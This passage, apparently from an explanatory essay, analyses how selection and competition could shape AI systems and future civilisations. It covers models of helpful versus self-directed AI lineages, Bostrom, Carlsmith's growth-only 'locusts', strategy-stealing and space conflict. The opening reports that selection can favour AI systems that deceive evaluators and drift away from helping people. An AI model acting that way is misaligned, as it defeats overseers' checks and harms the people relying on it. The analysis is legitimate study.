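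The upper limit on penalties depends on fakers never getting caught. A test that exposed some of them would let people use stronger penalties. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* finds a similar problem. When deceiving evaluators helps a system spread more than its real ability would, selection favours both ability and deception.

Help that depends on penalties can fade once the penalties end. Suppose helping reduces a system's fitness by 5%, 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, and people no longer favour helpful systems in any way. The ratio of helpful to self-directed systems then falls to about 8% of its starting value in one human generation.

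Selection can also be much slower. In the earlier illustration, a lineage with 60% helpful copies gains on a fully helpful one by only about 4.4% a generation, so it needs about 210 generations, or between 50 and 210 years, to go from 1% to 99%. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), proves that selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best type starts out rare enough. The share of helpful copies may therefore differ greatly for decades from the share that selection eventually favours.

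### Copies that act alike

The insurance argument needs copies of the same lineage to behave differently from one another. Lo and Zhao assume that each copy chooses independently, so a lineage can always have some helpful copies when a failure comes. But copies of one model often respond to the same situation in the same way. If all copies make the same choice in each generation, a lineage cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either full help or none:

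| Accuracy of human repair | Favoured share if copies choose independently | Favoured share if they all act alike |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

The table uses the same example, with no self-repair. Acting alike helps people when human repair is accurate and hurts them when it is less accurate. Between 80% and 90% accuracy, slightly worse checking could switch the favoured type from fully helpful to fully self-directed.

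The model also assumes that people can restore some copies of a lineage and not others. This is realistic if each copy needs its own computer or budget, but not if the failure is in software the copies share. When a company repairs a model's trained parameters, the repair reaches every copy, including those that helped no one. Accuracy within the lineage is then no better than chance, and under Lo and Zhao's formula, copies have no reason to help.

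People could still choose between whole lineages, much as Muir chose between cages of hens, by restoring the models with good records and abandoning the rest. Some self-directed copies would be restored with the helpful ones, but a lineage that rarely helped would risk losing all its copies. Lo and Zhao do not model this kind of selection. It would require people to have a practical alternative, because they could not credibly threaten to abandon a model that their hospitals or power stations needed.

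## Whether values that cost resources can survive in the long run

In Lo and Zhao's model, a tendency to help people survives selection only where it benefits the helper. The same problem applies to other things people value that use up resources, such as leisure, art or care for the sick. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that uncontrolled competition could gradually eliminate everything we care about, even while technology kept improving.

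Bostrom described two ways this could happen. Minds that run on computers might hand over more and more tasks to specialised software, until no conscious mind was left. Or conscious minds might survive, but those that only worked would outcompete those that also joked, played and made music. He suggested that such activities may have evolved partly to display ability, and that future minds might find ways to show what they can do that use fewer resources.

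Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the rise of farming as a precedent. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were worse fed and sicker. Most people would probably not have chosen this change. But farming also made possible much that people now value, so a future that nobody chose is not necessarily bad.

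### Half a percentage point a year

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests all it can and grows at 5% a year. The other spends slightly more on what it values and grows at 4.5%. With continuous compounding, the ratio of their wealth after t years is e^(0.005t):

| | After 200 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Faster group's wealth, compared with the slower group's | 2.7 times | about 150 times |
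| Slower group's share of the total | 27% | 0.7% |
| Slower group's wealth, compared with its own starting point | 8,100 times | 35 billion billion times |

The slower group loses share even as it grows enormously, like the slower of Lewontin's two strains of bacteria. How much a group spends matters more here than how well it spends, just as a patient trader could outlast a more accurate one.

The last figure in the table is a reason to doubt the example, because resources would run out long before then. *How to make the future better* puts the energy available in the solar system at about a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. If the two groups already used all of that sunlight, and their energy use grew as fast as their wealth, they would reach the limit in a little over 400 years, when the slower group would still have about 11% of the total. If growth then stopped, the slower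 group's share would stop falling.

The half-point gap would also have to last, because at that rate a type needs about 1,840 years to go from 1% of all wealth to 99%. Assadi points out that technology has recently changed too fast for selection to spread the practices best suited to any one stage. Hutchinson's algae coexisted for a similar reason. But if technology eventually stops advancing, a small advantage could last long enough to matter.

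### Locusts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addresses this problem in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, but sets aside several easier versions of it. One is whether people can compete as workers. He thinks that in the long run they cannot, but that their values might survive anyway, because AI systems could earn money and fight on their behalf, just as a parent can hire a security guard to protect a child. Carlsmith also sets aside technical alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people value.

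He is also not mainly concerned with races that leave every competitor worse off. Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) describes colonists who waste vast resources to reach new stars before their rivals. If all of them would rather go slower, they would all gain from agreeing on limits, though such an agreement may be hard to reach and enforce.

The hardest case involves what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. An AI system that wants to make as many paperclips as it can needs some resources left at the end, so it would agree not to waste them. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and it would lose nothing it cared about. Its rivals cannot do the same without destroying what they wanted to keep. They also cannot negotiate an end to the race, because the locust wants only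 to keep growing and consuming as fast as it can.

Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to pick the values that are hardest to compete with. Nobody has shown that full locusts would ever arise. A milder form is easier to imagine, because an agent that comes to value growth for its own sake will put fewer resources into everything else. He also doubts that a world of locusts would be completely worthless, since they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious. But he thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible, and that this is reason enough for people not to simply let competition run.

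### Growing first and spending later

One reply is that agents with other values can grow just as fast and spend later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called a version of this the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019, borrowing a term from game theory. In some two-player games, the second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it and win. Christiano's version assumes that people with similar resources and AI systems of their own could copy whatever an AI system with different goals does to gain influence. If so, people who start with 99% of the world's resources should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

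In the growth example, a group that copied its rival would keep its 50% share as long as it kept copying. But if it saved for 200 years and then returned to 4.5% growth for 800, its share would fall to 1.8%, which is not much better than 0.7%. Delaying spending works only if the competition ends, or the group can at least spend without losing what it has.

The group must also still want to spend when the time comes. If 0.5% of its wealth passed each year to heirs who cared only about growth, its original values would lose influence as quickly as if it had been spending all along. AI could reduce this problem because, as Assadi notes, AI systems need not age, can correct errors in stored information and might be reset if their goals change. Nobody has tested whether these features would keep a complicated set of values intact for centuries.

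Some strategies are also difficult or impossible to copy:

- **Moral limits.** An agent that refuses to lie or to cause suffering cannot use a strategy that depends on either.
- **Vulnerability.** People need air, food and a habitable planet, so they have more to protect than a rival made of machines.
- **Short-sightedness.** Christiano worried that many people would neglect the distant future or hand their resources to AI systems with other goals.
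- **Persuasion.** Some values may be easier to spread by argument or manipulation than others.

In space, carrying extra values could be only a tiny disadvantage. Assadi traces this argument to the researcher Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012. A self-copying probe needs so much equipment and information that instructions to create something worthwhile later would add almost nothing to its weight. If those instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would arrive about four days late after travelling ten billion light-years at close to the speed of light. The expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach, so probes can't travel far enough for such a small difference to matter. In an endless universe, though, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones.

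Shulman's argument covers the resources needed to carry the instructions, but not the advantage locusts might gain by burning galaxies. If that made them 1% faster, their rivals would arrive about 100 million years after them. Shulman expected other colonists to burn resources too while it helped them claim more, and to stop as unclaimed places ran out, so they could keep the last places they reached instead of burning them. How much speed colonists could gain by burning a galaxy is an open question of physics and engineering.

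### Attack and defence

A group that stops growing to enjoy what it has needs a way to keep it. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean remained hunter-gatherers long after farmers had taken over the good land on the major continents. According to Assadi, the sea protected them until ships could reach the islands. Distance could protect settlers in space in a similar way, since an attacker would have to bring weapons across many light-years while the defender could prepare at home. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* argues for this view, although its author cautions that they are not a physicist.

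The advantage defenders need depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker has to spend ten times as much as the defender to win. If a group spends a tenth of its wealth on defence, conquering it costs as much as everything the group owns, so even a far richer attacker would gain nothing. An attacker that wants to eliminate the group even at a loss is more dangerous. In the growth example, the faster-growing group becomes ten times as rich as the slower one after about 460 years. From then on, it could win even if the slower group spent everything on defence.

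Some weapons might also destroy territory without capturing it. Physicists have considered the possibility of vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a lower-energy state and destroy everything in its path. If a small group could trigger it, greater wealth would not protect anyone. Very large structures in space may be unable to dodge an attack.

The most important unknown is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Assadi calls the final balance unclear, and it depends on weapons that nobody has built. If defenders have a large and lasting advantage, slow growers can keep what they hold, and even locusts need not displace them. Otherwise, every group has to keep up with the most aggressive one. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe should make attacks between groups of galaxies impossible, but their inhabitants have to survive until then.

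A group that perfectly defends what it owns can still see its share of all resources shrink if another group claims unowned resources faster. If two groups started with equal holdings and the faster one then claimed a billion times their combined holdings, the slower one would be left with about half a billionth of the total. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent superiority this way, without using military force. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* accordingly counts widespread space settlement among the events that are fairly likely to happen within our lifetimes and could shape the future for an extremely long time.

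### Agreements and central control

Bostrom argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which kinds of agents spread. In the growth example, an authority could tax the faster group 0.5% of its wealth each year, which would reduce its growth to 4.5%. The authority would have to keep collecting the tax, because a lapse of 200 years would let the faster group's wealth grow by a factor of 2.7 relative to the slower group's.

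A small advantage would at least give the authority time to act. If locusts started with a millionth of all wealth and grew half a percentage point a year faster than everyone else, they would need about 2,800 years to reach half. With an advantage of 50 points, they would need about 28. The authority could stop them most easily while they were rare, but it might then have trouble recognising them or justifying the controls.

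An authority with enough power to stop locusts could also become a tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate without falling behind, and that stagnation might even make it more stable. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) is unsure whether competition or a unified government will decide the future, and doubts that ending large-scale competition would end suffering. Carlsmith also fears central control, but thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, at least from locust-like agents.

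Assadi names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong defensive advantage. If a future that nobody chose is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

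If each of these probabilities is 50%, the result is 12.5%. To get below 1%, someone would have to be almost 80% confident in each safeguard, assuming the earlier ones had failed. This calculation doesn't account for the chance that humanity dies out first, or for whether the unchosen future would be good.

### When competition rewards cooperation

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition can produce values people would recognise. Like Hutchinson, he pointed out that competition has not made all plankton alike. Human values also arose from fierce competition. Affection and kindness helped people work together, anger helped them punish cheats, and curiosity helped them find new ways to survive. A group whose members cooperate can defeat the same number of individuals fighting alone, so selection can favour cooperation even among agents that care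 only about their own success.

According to Millidge, cooperation requires agents to have roughly equal power, chances for mutual gain, ways to communicate and detect cheating, and memory of how others have behaved. Suppose that in each round, two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray, while an agent that betrays a cooperator gets 5. If betrayal ends cooperation for good, cooperating does at least as well as betraying only when the chance of another round is at least 50%.

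The last condition is that agents cannot calculate the best action in every situation. They then rely on general rules, such as not stealing, and Millidge regards these rules as the origin of many moral values. An AI system that could work out exactly when betrayal would benefit it might cooperate most of the time without having any such rule.

AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than people do. Millidge suggests they could share thoughts directly, remember every past betrayal and inspect one another's internal workings. They might cooperate so closely that they merged into larger minds. But several of the experiments with language-model agents show that communication and repeated interaction are not always enough to sustain cooperation. In Willis and colleagues' games, for example, welfare was much lower in large groups.

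Agents that cooperate may also have no reason to include anyone too weak to help or harm them, much as farmers stopped breeding horses once they no longer needed them. Millidge gives a good reason to expect cooperation in a competitive future, but a much weaker one to expect concern for people who have nothing to trade.

Rough equality of power is the condition most at risk from unequal growth. Millidge points out that an agent can be stronger than any single rival and still be weaker than all of them together. If ten groups start with equal wealth and one grows half a percentage point faster, the other nine together stay richer than it for about 440 years. They could use that time to restrain it if they recognised the danger and agreed on what to do.
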